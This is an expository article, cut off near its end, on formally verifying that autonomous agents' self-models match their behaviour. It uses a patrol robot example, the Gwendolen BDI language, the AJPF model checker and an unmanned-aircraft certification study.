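# Verifying self-aware autonomous agents: checking that an agent's model of itself matches its behaviour

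## What is a self-model, and what would make it correct?

A self-model is a system's representation of itself, which it uses to decide what to do. It may cover the system's goals, the effects of its actions, the condition of its parts and its operating limits. Engineers give self-models to some robots, vehicles and spacecraft so that the machines can detect when an action no longer works as it did, or explain a choice to their operators. Both uses depend on the model being correct. Verifying a self-aware autonomous agent means checking that its self-model is correct, using mathematical methods as far as possible. "Self-aware" here means that the system can represent and use facts about itself, and does not imply conscious experience.

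*Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, works through the example of a robot that patrols four waypoints, going from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. It can also take other direct routes, such as 0 to 3 and 3 to 1. Its self-model contains an entry for each movement. In the entry for the move from 0 to 1, the precondition is that the robot is at 0, and the result is that it is at 1. Then an obstacle appears between 0 and 1, the navigation software steers around it, and the robot ends up at 3. The result given in the self-model is now false, even though nothing in the robot has broken.

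### The basic terms

The agent is the software that makes the robot's high-level decisions without direct human intervention. In the patrol robot, it decides to visit waypoint 1 next. Other software plans a path to get there and drives the motors, and further software turns sensor readings into reports such as "the robot is at waypoint 0". The agent stores these reports as beliefs, which in this field are statements that the program treats as true.

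The whole robot, including its agent, wheels and sensors, is an autonomous system. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher use the term for a system that makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. An automatic system follows a script, and an adaptive one adjusts quickly to whatever its sensors register. In their example, a legged robot that walks in a straight line, taking shorter steps on ice and lifting its feet higher on sand, is adaptive. It would be autonomous only if it could also turn aside to examine something of interest. They acknowledge that the distinction is often hard to draw, but it matters for self-models because an autonomous system's actions depend on its goals as well as its surroundings, and an observer often cannot tell from the behaviour which goal produced it.

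The same book defines verification as checking that a product matches its specification, and validation as checking that it meets the real need. A patrol robot could satisfy "visit all four waypoints" and still be useless if the leaking pipe is somewhere else. Formal verification uses mathematics, particularly logical proof, to compare a system with its specification. For example, one could prove that the patrol agent never orders the move from 0 to 1 unless it believes the robot is at 0.

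A proof needs an exactly worded requirement, and for behaviour that unfolds over time the usual language is temporal logic. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Always, if the robot is at waypoint 0, it eventually reaches waypoint 1" becomes

□(at(0) → ◇at(1)),

where □ stands for "always" and ◇ for "eventually".

Model checking automatically tests such a requirement against every possible execution of a model. Suppose the model of the patrol records the robot's position and whether each of the four legs of the route is clear or blocked. That gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64 situations, and the checker explores every possible transition between them. If the model leaves out blockages, the requirement above holds. If the leg from 0 to 1 can become permanently blocked, the checker returns a counterexample in which the robot repeatedly sets out from 0 but never reaches 1.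 Both results are mathematically sound, and they differ because whoever built the model made different assumptions about blockages.

A runtime monitor is a program that observes the running system and reports when a stated condition fails. It could raise an alarm whenever the patrol robot finishes the move from 0 to 1 and the position sensor places it anywhere but at 1. A monitor checks only the execution that happens, so the absence of an alarm proves nothing about other executions. A requirement that the robot "eventually" reach waypoint 1 is also hard to monitor, because a robot that has not yet arrived may still do so. Adding a deadline, say five minutes, lets the monitor report a failure if the robot has not arrived by then.

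### How machines came to have models of themselves

Early work on self-models looked only at what an agent believes. Konolige (1985), in *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, set out to explain a robot agent's knowledge of its own beliefs, in a form that programmers could use to build introspective robots. Logicians often idealise such an agent as knowing everything that it believes and everything that it does not. But for a real program to establish that the patrol robot has no belief about whether the door at waypoint 2 is locked, it must search its stored beliefs and whatever follows from them, and it may run out of time first. Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, treats belief as a computation so that the theory can include such limits. In this setting, whether a self-belief is correct depends only on what the program believes. The self-belief "I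 believe that I am at 0" is true if the program has stored the belief "I am at 0", wherever the robot actually is.

Autonomic computing extended the idea to the condition of a system's parts. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed systems that manage themselves once administrators have set high-level objectives. Each element would pair a resource, such as a database or a printer, with a manager that monitors the resource, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. In one example, an accounting system installs five new software modules, and minutes later tests find faulty output from three of them. The system returns to its old version, and a diagnostic component uses log files and its knowledge of the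 dependencies between modules to identify one of the three as the cause. If that knowledge were out of date, the component could identify the wrong module. Kephart and Chess expected verification to be hard because designers would struggle to anticipate the environments of large systems and could hardly build test systems of realistic size.

In *Self-aware Computing Systems*, Lewis, Platzner and colleagues (2016) drew on psychology and widened the self-model again to cover a system's internal state, capabilities, goals, behaviour and interactions, calling the result computational self-awareness. Their glossary separates private self-awareness, which is based on phenomena inside the system, from public self-awareness, which is based on phenomena outside it and includes knowledge of the system's effect on its surroundings. The patrol robot's knowledge of its battery charge is private, and its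 knowledge that it is blocking a corridor is public. They also describe meta-self-awareness, a system's knowledge of its own self-awareness processes, such as how well its learning is currently working. Engineers were already building such systems, but the book's foreword, by Bellman, Schmeck and Tyrrell, notes that the field still lacked formal frameworks for arguing rigorously about how they behave.

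### Questions for a self-aware system

Dennis and Fisher (2020) try to close that gap in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They have a symbolic agent make an autonomous system's key decisions, so that people can inspect its intentions and verification tools can analyse them. They apply this approach to robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine ethics, where people will want an agent to answer quite different questions about itself, such as what it currently believes and wants, or whether its plans conform to an ethical norm.

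The patrol robot's agent can report its beliefs and goals with little more than a list: it believes that the robot is at 0 and has the goal of being at 1. Answering the question about norms takes more. Suppose that waypoint 3 lies in someone's bedroom and that a norm forbids the robot to enter at night. The agent needs the norm in a form it can compare with its plans, and it needs an accurate forecast of where its moves will lead. With the obstacle between 0 and 1, the agent orders a move to waypoint 1, compares that move with the norm and finds no conflict. The comparison is correct, but the agent's description of the move is false, and the robot rolls into the bedroom.

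### Four kinds of match

So it is not enough to ask whether a self-model is correct in general. A self-model can match its system, or fail to, in at least four respects:

- The goals and reasons that the system states are the ones that drive its actions.
- Its action descriptions predict the real effects of those actions.
- Its record of which parts work is true.
- Its assumptions about its operating conditions hold.

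Goals and reasons come first because they are the hardest to see from outside. Suppose the patrol robot leaves its round at waypoint 0, drives straight to waypoint 3 and reports that it went there to carry out an inspection. But the charger is beside waypoint 3, and the rule that fired was one for saving the battery. The journey looks the same either way, but if an operator cancels the inspection, the robot still goes to waypoint 3. This suggests that we can test whether a stated reason causes an action by removing the reason, keeping everything else unchanged, and checking whether the action changes. The test can fail when there are two reasons. If the inspection and the low battery would each have been enough to send the robot to waypoint 3, removing either one changes nothing, even though both were reasons for the trip.

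An action description states what must hold before an action and what should hold after it. Stringer and colleagues write it as a triple, {Pre} A {Post}. For the move from 0 to 1 this is

{at(0)} move(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1)},

where the minus sign marks a belief to delete and the plus sign a belief to add. Read strictly, the description is correct if every execution of the move that begins with the robot at 0 ends with the robot at 1. The obstacle that diverts the robot to waypoint 3 supplies the mismatch. The strict reading is probably too demanding for anything with wheels, since a single skid would refute it, and in practice someone has to decide how much failure to tolerate.

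Whether a description is true also depends on how much it includes. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, consider a Mars rover that drives around a blockage and arrives at the right place late. The description is still true if it gives only the destination, but false if it also sets a limit on time or energy. A false description can also give the agent false beliefs. Stringer and colleagues point out that many agent programming languages update an agent's beliefs directly from the action description, without checking the world. An agent of that design would record the diverted robot as standing at waypoint 1.

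The record of which parts work can be wrong even when every movement goes to plan. Suppose the patrol robot's camera has frozen and keeps sending the last picture it took, while its software still reports "working". The robot visits all four waypoints on time and files four worthless inspections. The self-model proposed in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* would not be able to handle a part that misreports its own condition in this way. The paper does not assume that the model's description of the domain is sound or complete, but it does assume that all reports and updates reaching the system are correct, which is a reasonable starting point for a research programme.

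Operating conditions are the easiest to overlook, because a false assumption may produce no symptom for a long time. Suppose engineers have proved that the patrol robot, travelling at 1 metre per second, always stops within 20 centimetres, and that the proof assumes a dry floor. By the simple friction formula v²/(2μg), the robot needs about 8 centimetres to stop when the friction coefficient μ is 0.6. If somebody mops the corridor and the coefficient drops to 0.1, it needs about 51 centimetres. The robot still pursues its stated goal, arrives at waypoint 1 and has working parts. But it has left the verified envelope, the set of conditions under which the proof holds, and nobody will notice until it has to stop for a person.

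### Why one check does not settle the others

In each of these cases the other three kinds of match can still hold, which suggests that they need separate checks. They also need different evidence. Whether a stated reason drives an action depends on the program's internals, so in principle one can settle it by examining the code or by running the agent with and without the reason. Reading the code cannot show that a corridor is clear, so that check needs observations of where the robot ends up, and enough of them to tell a lasting change from an accident. Detecting a frozen camera requires a test that does not rely on the camera's own report, such as showing it a new object. A sensor that detects water on the floor helps only if somebody has recorded that the proof assumes a dry floor.

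A proof can hide a mismatch between an agent's self-model and its behaviour. If a model checker is given the patrol agent and the description stating that the move from 0 to 1 always ends at 1, it will confirm that a robot at 0 eventually reaches 1, because the description already assumes that the move succeeds. If that description is wrong, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion may not hold for the real robot. The proof rules out errors in the agent's own logic, but it gives no independent support to the description.

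A faithful explanation can still be false. Suppose the earlier agent, which updates its beliefs without looking, is a robot standing at waypoint 3. It takes a photograph and reports, "I took this picture because I am at waypoint 1." Its belief about waypoint 1 did trigger the photograph, so the stated reason passes the test for reasons even though it is false. A robot can also cite a true fact about its surroundings that played no part in its decision. An accident investigator would want to know which error had occurred, because the first calls for a repair to the robot's model of the world and the second for a repair to the way it produces explanations.

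Inferring one kind of match from another is risky for the same reason. If the move from 0 to 1 fails four times in a row, the cause could be a worn wheel motor or a pile of boxes in the way. A system that marks the motor as broken whenever a move fails will sometimes correct its action descriptions while introducing an error into its record of parts.

A self-model can match in all four respects and still leave things out. If a patrol robot's self-model never mentions the camera, it cannot be wrong about the camera. Judging correctness therefore also requires a list of questions the system should be able to answer about itself. If the operators need to know whether last night's inspections were real, a self-model that covers only movement is inadequate, even if every entry is accurate.

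## How is an agent built so that its self-model can be inspected?

To check a robot's self-model, engineers must first be able to find it. If one large program runs the patrol robot, the goal of reaching waypoint 1 may be spread over thousands of lines of steering code and not stored in any single place in memory. Engineers usually solve this by having a separate agent make the high-level decisions, and by writing that agent in a language whose data structures are beliefs, goals and intentions.

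### One agent among other software

Engineers call this arrangement a hybrid agent architecture because it combines step-by-step decisions with continuous control. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) divide the work by level in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. The control system handles tight loops between sensing and reacting, and the agent manages long-term goals. In the patrol robot, the control system might correct the wheel speeds fifty times a second, while the agent decides where to go next once per leg.

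The robot's sensors produce numbers, but the agent's plans use beliefs, so something has to translate between them. The sensors may place the robot at coordinates (2.31, 0.04), for example, while the plans refer to that position only as at(0). Dennis and colleagues put this translation in a separate component, an abstraction engine, so that engineers can see it and use it in verification. If the engine reports at(0) whenever the robot is within 20 centimetres of the waypoint's centre, anyone who inspects the agent needs to know that at(0) means "within 20 centimetres".

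An older approach puts decisions and control into one mathematical object, a hybrid automaton. It has a set of states, equations for how quantities such as speed change in each state, and rules for jumping between states. Dennis and colleagues object that this mixes the design of decisions with the design of control and makes it hard to extract an explanation of why the system made a decision. Checking also takes more computation as the decisions grow more complex, because engineers must often treat the whole system as a unit.

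A single large neural network could also drive the patrol robot by turning camera images into motor commands. An engineer can read every number in such a network, but none is labelled "goal" or "belief about position". Researchers sometimes find patterns of activity that track the robot's position, but each finding is a hypothesis that needs its own experiments. In a symbolic agent, by contrast, the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) chooses actions by looking up the stored beliefs and goals, so if the goal of reaching waypoint 1 is missing, the agent does not pursue it.

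The hybrid design lets people inspect only the agent's decisions. If the perception software uses a neural network to recognise waypoints, they can read the network's output, at(0), but the network itself is still hard to interpret.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions as parts of a program

Most agents of this kind follow the beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) model, which computer scientists adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, usually together with the plans for reaching them.

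Gwendolen, which appeared in 2008, is one of many BDI programming languages. It grew out of an earlier one, Jason, and its designers wanted agent programs that people could formally verify. A Gwendolen programmer supplies plans of the form

event : {guard} ← body

The event triggers the plan, the guard is a condition that the agent checks against its beliefs, and the body is a list of things to do, called deeds. A deed can be an action, a change of belief or the adoption of a new goal. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer and colleagues write the whole patrol as four plans, one for each leg. The first is

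```
+!at(1) : {B at(0)} ← move(0,1), +!at(2);
```

The exclamation mark stands for a goal, the plus sign for adding it, and B for "the agent believes". This plan applies when the agent has just acquired the goal of being at waypoint 1 and believes it is at waypoint 0. It moves the robot to 1 and then adds the goal of being at 2, which triggers the second plan. The other three plans have the same form, with move(1, 2), move(2, 3) and move(3, 0) as their actions. The last one adds the goal of being at 1 again, so one initial goal is enough to keep the robot circling.

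### One turn of the reasoning cycle

An interpreter runs these plans by repeating a fixed cycle. Stringer (2025), in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis that extends Gwendolen, sets out its six stages:

- A: select an intention to work on, or sleep if every intention is empty or suspended.
- B: find the plans that apply to that intention.
- C: choose one of them, by default the first in the programmer's list, and put its deeds on the intention.
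- D: execute the top deed.
- E: collect new perceptions and messages.
- F: process the messages, then return to A.

Textbooks tend to start their descriptions of agents with perception, which is stage E here. The stages form a loop, so the choice of starting stage matters only on the first pass.

Gwendolen stores an intention as a stack of rows, each pairing a deed with the event that put it there. Suppose the robot is at waypoint 0 and the agent has just committed to the goal of being at waypoint 1. The top row then holds the event +!at(1) and the empty deed ε, which marks a goal with no plan yet. One full turn goes as follows, with the top row of the intention written first.

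| Stage | What happens | Beliefs | Goals | Intentions (event: deed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent has committed to the goal | at(0) | at(1) | +!at(1): ε |
| A | It selects its only intention | at(0) | at(1) | +!at(1): ε |
| B | The first plan matches the event, and its guard holds | at(0) | at(1) | +!at(1): ε |
| C | The plan's two deeds replace the empty one | at(0) | at(1) | +!at(1): move(0,1)<br>+!at(1): +!at(2) |
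| D | The robot drives to waypoint 1 | at(0) | at(1) | +!at(1): +!at(2) |
| E | The sensors place the robot at 1 | at(0) | at(1) | +!at(1): +!at(2)<br>New intentions: add at(1); remove at(0) |
| F | There are no messages to process | at(0) | at(1) | As after stage E |

At the end of the turn, the robot is at waypoint 1, but its agent still believes it is at waypoint 0. Under the rules Stringer gives, a newly perceived belief first arrives as a deed on an intention, and it joins the agent's beliefs only when the agent executes that deed. This delay is normally harmless, but if the agent spent its next two turns on the patrol, it would adopt the goal at(2) and find no plan for it, because the only one requires the belief at(1). Programmers can prevent this by changing the order in which the agent selects intentions, or by locking an intention so that the agent completes a series of belief changes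 before any other reasoning.

### Where the answers are stored

An operator can see what the agent is doing by reading the top of its current intention. After stage C, that is move(0, 1).

The event column shows why the robot is acting. Both rows contain the event +!at(1), so the robot is driving because its goal is to be at waypoint 1. The reason it chose this plan is harder to recover. The plan passed its guard because the agent believed at(0), but the rows store only events, deeds and the values of any variables, and the agent is about to delete that belief. Unless the programmer has kept a log, someone who asks a minute later will have to look up the plan and infer what the agent must have believed.

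Verification tools can use the same structures. AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, has a requirements language that defines each mental term so that a program can check it. In Dennis and colleagues' version, an agent believes something if it follows from the stored beliefs, and has a goal if the goal is in the stored set. It intends something if that is one of its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it. By these definitions, the patrol agent has the goal at(1) from the start of the turn but intends it only from stage C. Gwendolen programmers use "intention" more loosely, to mean the whole stack, even before it contains a plan.

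The four plans only partly answer the question "What can it do?" They show which goals the agent can pursue and from where. If the robot is at waypoint 2 and somebody asks it to go to 1, for example, no plan applies. But the plans do not record what the actions achieve. Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, point out that Gwendolen and several related languages traditionally leave an action's preconditions and effects to software outside the agent, where the agent cannot access them. Such an agent can order move(0, 1) without any information about where the move leads. It needs action descriptions to answer the question fully.

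### What an action should do

The triple {Pre} A {Post} is a claim about how an action changes the state of the world. Write s for the state before the action, s′ for the state after it, and s ⊨ Pre for "Pre holds in s". The description is then correct if, for every state s,

s ⊨ Pre and s —do(A)→ s′ together imply s′ ⊨ Post.

Cardoso and colleagues define the execution of an action this way, but they add in words that the postconditions will hold if the action ends in success. If "success" means only that the postconditions hold, no run could contradict the description, because a move that ends at waypoint 3 would count as a failure and the claim applies only to successes. Observations can refute the description only if it includes an independent sign of success, such as a signal from the navigation software that the route is finished, or a limit on how often the action may fail.

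Languages also use the same triple differently. In GOAL and 3APL, two other BDI languages, the agent executes an action only if the preconditions hold, and afterwards adds the postconditions to its beliefs. In the version of Gwendolen that Stringer and colleagues use, the agent waits for the action to finish and compares the state of the world with the postconditions to decide whether the action worked, so the description serves as a prediction that the agent can discover to be false. This version does not require the preconditions to hold before the agent acts, or add the postconditions to its beliefs afterwards.

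A description can contain variables, so that one entry covers many actions. For a robot that can drive directly between any two waypoints, a single line is enough:

{at(X), X ≠ Y} move(X, Y) {−at(X), +at(Y)}

Four waypoints give 4 × 3 = 12 such moves. Writing them out separately takes more work, but an obstacle between waypoints 0 and 1 then makes only one of the twelve entries false. The general form is a single line that becomes false as soon as any move fails, and someone has to add an exception.

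### Actions that take time

In the triple, a move is a single jump from one state to another, but a real robot spends a minute or two in the corridor. Gwendolen's basic actions have the same limitation, because the agent does no other reasoning until the action ends and so cannot react if a person steps out in front of it. Programmers get round this by writing an action that only starts the movement, followed by a "wait for" instruction that suspends the intention until the agent acquires a particular belief, such as at(1). If the agent never acquires that belief, the intention stays suspended.

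In 2014 Dennis and Fisher proposed a longer form of action description to deal with this. Stringer writes it as

a : (φₛ, φ_f, φₐ)

where a is the action, φₛ the condition for success, φ_f the condition for failure and φₐ the condition for aborting. The agent starts the action, suspends the intention and carries on with other work until it believes one of the three conditions. For the move from 0 to 1, a programmer might choose:

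- success: the robot is at 1;
- failure: the wheels have stopped and the robot is still at 0;
- abort: five minutes have passed, or something has pressed the bumper.

After a success, the intention continues with its next deed. After a failure, Stringer's agent records the outcome and tries the action again, whereas Dennis and Fisher's proposal sent the goal back for replanning. An abort stops the movement and is meant for cases where another attempt would be unsafe.

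These conditions work only for outcomes the programmer thought of. Suppose the obstacle diverts the robot to waypoint 3, where it stops. The success condition is false because the robot is not at 1, and the failure condition is false because it is not at 0, so the intention stays suspended until the five minutes are up. A better failure condition, obvious once someone has seen this happen, would be "the wheels have stopped and the robot is anywhere but at 1".

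### When one move can stand in for another

With explicit descriptions, an agent can also work out whether one action could replace another. Suppose that move(0, 1) follows a stored path by counting wheel turns, and that a worn tyre has made the count unreliable. The robot has a second way of getting there. The action follow(0, 1) uses feedback control: it measures the distance to a marker at waypoint 1, corrects the steering, and measures again until the robot arrives. The two descriptions are

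{at(0)} move(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1)}

{at(0), sees(marker1)} follow(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1), +lamp(on)}

because the robot needs to see the marker and switches on a lamp to do so.

Cardoso and colleagues give a test for such a swap. Each plan has its own precondition and postcondition. A new body may replace the old one if, in every run where only the plan's own actions change the world, each action's precondition is true when the agent reaches it and the plan's postcondition is true at the end. For example, one leg of the patrol has to bring the robot from at(0) to at(1). Replacing move(0, 1) with follow(0, 1) alone fails the test, because at(0) can be true while the robot is facing the wall and cannot see the marker.

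Suppose that the robot can also turn towards a marker:

{at(0)} turn_to(1) {+sees(marker1)}

The body [turn_to(1); follow(0, 1)] passes. The leg begins with at(0), the only precondition for turning. After the turn, at(0) still holds because nothing has deleted it, and sees(marker1) also holds, so the precondition of follow(0, 1) is true. The leg ends with at(1), as required. The lamp does not affect the test because the plan's postcondition does not mention it. If the night staff have asked for darkness in the corridor, somebody has to state that requirement separately.

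The test compares descriptions with each other, and Cardoso and colleagues assume that the descriptions are complete and correct and that the surroundings don't change while the plan runs. These simplifications are reasonable for defining a replacement, but in practice an agent needs a replacement because one of its descriptions has just turned out to be wrong, often because the surroundings have changed. It would be odd to then have complete confidence in all the other descriptions.

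### A separate layer for functions and components

A different design, which roboticists call metacontrol, starts with the robot's parts, such as its motors and laser scanner, which the descriptions so far leave out. A separate layer above the ordinary control software reasons over an ontology, a structured description of the robot's functions, its components and how the components can provide those functions. For the patrol robot, the ontology might record that the robot can find its position with either the laser scanner or the camera. When the scanner fails, the layer identifies the lost function and switches to the camera.

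Cardoso and colleagues review a similar design from manufacturing, in which a control system uses ontology-based knowledge to regenerate the description it plans with after a physical malfunction or a change in the factory's products or goals. They also distinguish between reconfiguring a robot's hardware, its low-level control software, and its agent's goals, plans and knowledge. An ontology of components seems best suited to the hardware and the control software, because it records what depends on what. Unlike the triple for move(0, 1), it can show that losing the scanner affects navigation. It would also need to include the agent's goals to explain why the robot went to waypoint 3 last night.

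The two designs can be combined. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer and colleagues propose a self-model that does the job of a system ontology but that the agent maintains, using reports from the other components. Sharing one model avoids the risk that two separate ones become inconsistent. Suppose the robot switches from its scanner to a camera that locates it only to within 50 centimetres. With separate models, a metacontrol layer could record the switch correctly while the abstraction engine went on reporting at(1) as though the position were accurate to within 20 centimetres.

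### The price of writing it all down

People have to write explicit self-models, which takes a lot of work. Each of the patrol robot's twelve moves needs a precondition, a postcondition and three terminating conditions, which makes 60 entries, not counting those for the camera and the charger. Real machines need far more. The first BDI system, the Procedural Reasoning System, monitored the thrusters of NASA's Space Shuttle for faults, and Stringer reports that it managed over 1,000 facts about them. He also says that BDI languages are not more widely used partly because it is easier to program the same behaviour in a mainstream language.

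The more serious drawback is that traditional BDI agents, as Stringer notes, rely on their programmers to predict at design time everything the agent will meet. Cardoso and colleagues mention a robot for sorting nuclear waste whose agent handled faults with plans its programmers had written in advance, which limited how far it could adapt as its hardware degraded. Agents that learn new action descriptions, and robots that build simulations of themselves from their own movements, need less foresight from their programmers, but they use the new self-model before anyone has checked it.

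Careful writing does not remove the problem entirely, because programmers usually write the plans and the action descriptions separately, and the two can disagree. Cardoso and colleagues warn that a hand-written plan may not be valid according to the agent's own action descriptions, and that a person or an algorithm must then repair it before the agent can reason about replacements. If someone mistyped the precondition of move(1, 2) as at(3), the Gwendolen patrol would run exactly as before, because its agent does not check preconditions before acting. The mistake would show up only when the agent tried to use that description to find a new route.

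## What does model checking prove about such an agent?

Model checking can prove that an agent's program makes the right choices, given what the agent believes. Whether the robot then ends up in the right place depends on assumptions about its sensors and motors, which need separate evidence. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a program model checker, which means it runs the agent's actual code, so engineers do not have to write a separate model of the agent and keep it consistent with the code.

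### Every execution, every perception

Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so it runs on a virtual machine, software that carries out the program's instructions one by one. NASA's Ames Research Center developed Java PathFinder, a virtual machine for checking programs. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, it saves the program's state, follows one possibility, then comes back and follows the others. AJPF adapts Java PathFinder to agents.

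The patrol agent's four plans contain no choices, so the branching has to come from its surroundings. Engineers replace the sensors and motors with a short Java program that supplies perceptions at random. AJPF branches at each random choice and explores every outcome, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013).

Suppose this substitute can report any of the four waypoints after a move, and the agent orders the move from 0 to 1. In one branch the report is at(1), and the patrol continues. In another it is at(3), so the agent adopts the goal of being at 2, finds no plan that starts from 3, and gets stuck. Someone who tested the robot only in a clear corridor would never see this failure.

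Two moves give 4² = 16 sequences of reports, and ten moves give more than a million. The search can still finish, because many sequences lead to the same beliefs, goals and intentions, and AJPF does not explore a state twice. But the number of different states has to be finite. If the agent stored a new belief after every lap ("lap 1", "lap 2" and so on), there would always be another state to visit.

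Somebody also has to decide which perceptions the substitute may supply. For a satellite agent, Dennis and colleagues took the list from the code of the abstraction engine, which contains every belief the engine can pass on. They assumed that reasoning takes no time, so perceptions changed only when the agent acted. Their search would therefore miss an error that occurs only if new information arrives while the agent is reasoning. They also had to shorten the list for some properties, because the number of states grows quickly as perceptions are added. One search covered 33 states when no thruster could fail, and another covered 16,609 when any of three thrusters could.

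*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a search over judgements instead of sensor readings. The agent chooses between two or three tasks for a robot, using Asimov's three laws as a test code of ethics. For each pair of tasks, the substitute environment reports that the first is better under a given law, that the second is, or that they are equal. Three tasks make three pairs, so a single law gives 3³ = 27 combinations. AJPF confirmed that whenever the agent chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second. The agent therefore applies the laws in the right order. Dennis and Fisher point out that this result does not show whether the preferences match those of the people affected.

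Another of their examples shows that the result depends on which property is checked. They gave a smart-home agent an ethical principle that forbids using a harmful effect as the means to a good one, and they counted having the lights on as slightly harmful because it uses electricity. During a fire at night, people needed the lights to find their way out, so the agent ruled out the evacuation. Because the agent applied its principle correctly, a check that it follows the principle would pass, but a check that it always evacuates the house in a fire would fail.

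### The property language

Engineers state what AJPF should check in a small formal language. Its grammar, with φ standing for any formula, is

φ ::= B f | G f | A f | I f | P(f) | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

The vertical bars separate the permitted forms, ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The letter f stands for an atomic statement without variables, such as at(1). In the full notation, B, G, A and I each carry an agent's name, which can be left out when there is only one agent. The table shows how these four apply to the patrol agent after stage C of its reasoning cycle, when it has just chosen the plan for reaching waypoint 1.

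| Formula | True when | Patrol agent after stage C |
|---|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs | B at(0) is true |
| G f | f is among its goals | G at(1) is true |
| I f | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | I at(1) is true |
| A f | f was the last action that changed the environment | A move(0,1) is false until stage D |
| P(f) | f holds in the simulated environment | P(at(0)) is true |

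The last two forms deal with time. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ eventually becomes true and φ holds until then. φ R ψ ("φ releases ψ") means that ψ holds up to and including the first moment when φ is true, or forever if φ never becomes true. ◊φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, □φ ("always φ") for false R φ, and φ ⇒ ψ ("φ implies ψ") for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

AJPF evaluates the first four forms by inspecting the agent's internal state. Gwendolen's interpreter shares a toolkit with those of related languages, so they all use the same Java data structures for beliefs, goals and intentions. To evaluate B f, AJPF uses the language's own rules of inference, so it also finds beliefs that the agent can infer but has not stored. For example, Dennis and colleagues describe a search robot that believes an area is empty if it believes every square there is empty. B area_empty becomes true as soon as the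 robot could infer this, which is also when a plan with that guard could apply.

The language has no way to write "for every". To state that the robot eventually believes it has visited every square of a 3 × 3 grid, Dennis and colleagues had to join nine separate statements, one for each square.

### An unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) applies this language to a larger agent. The Gwendolen agent, called the Executive, flies a simulated unmanned aircraft through eleven flight phases, from waiting at one airport to taxiing in at another. It regularly requests information from seven subsystems, including a sensor for nearby aircraft, a fuel gauge and a route planner. The team wrote 23 formal properties, based mainly on the British Rules of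 the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship.

One rule covers two aircraft that approach each other head-on and are in danger of colliding: "each shall alter its course to the right." The team wrote it as

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◊B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The property is that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency avoidance phase. AJPF confirmed this for every execution under the perceptions supplied.

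The formula doesn't mention turning right, so an aircraft that always swerved left would also satisfy it. Webster and colleagues consider the translation adequate because the route planner, a separate component, will calculate a route that steers the aircraft to the right. They use the same formula for two other rules, one requiring the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and one forbidding flight so close to other aircraft that it creates a danger, so the formula leaves out what distinguishes the three. The formula also sets no deadline, so an Executive that took a minute to react would satisfy it.

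Fisher and colleagues give a version of the rule that does include the direction, written for an earlier and simpler agent:

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

This is closer to the rule, but it still concerns what the agent believes about its direction, just as the flight phase is something the agent believes. In the landing plans published by Webster and colleagues, the Executive itself writes its new phase into its beliefs and then sends a message to the vehicle subsystem. If it enters emergency avoidance in the same way, the first formula would still be true if the message were lost and the aircraft flew straight on.

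The paper prints AJPF's run statistics for a different property, which happens to concern the agent's self-model. The Executive should eventually delete every belief about its fuel level:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◊¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N the number of the reading. If an old reading stayed in memory, the Executive could hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route for which it had too little. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes, after 28 states. The Executive received fuel readings at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two. After the team added the missing deletion, AJPF explored 365 states in just under two hours and found no error. Exploring so few states took that long because AJPF had to execute about 1.7 billion program instructions. Simulated flights had missed the fault because the simulated aircraft always carried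 enough fuel.

This is good evidence that the method finds important mistakes, but the checker can also contain mistakes. Webster and colleagues note that AJPF would have to pass a rigorous assessment before aviation regulators could accept its results.

Some rules involve distances, and for those a random stream of alerts is not enough. To check that the aircraft keeps at least 500 feet from others, the team built a simple physical model of two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height. They cut the Executive down to the plans it needed for avoidance and checked

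□¬B separationUnsafe

where the agent acquires the belief separationUnsafe if the distance falls below 500 feet. The property held for every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres, in steps of one metre.

They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator. One likely reason was that the modelled aircraft turned instantly. When the team gave it a realistic turning rate, the closest approach in the model fell to 929 feet. The model still overestimates that distance by 109 feet, which is an error in the unsafe direction. Both distances are well above 500 feet, but an error of that size would matter in a closer encounter.

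Adding physical detail can also make a proof less general. With a sensor that reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", AJPF checks both cases. But if no aircraft approaches head-on in a more detailed model, the avoidance plans never run, so AJPF doesn't check them. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

### From facts to beliefs

All these formulas describe the agent's beliefs, and Dennis and colleagues make this shift the basis of their method. Engineers would normally want to prove □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

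□B ¬bad

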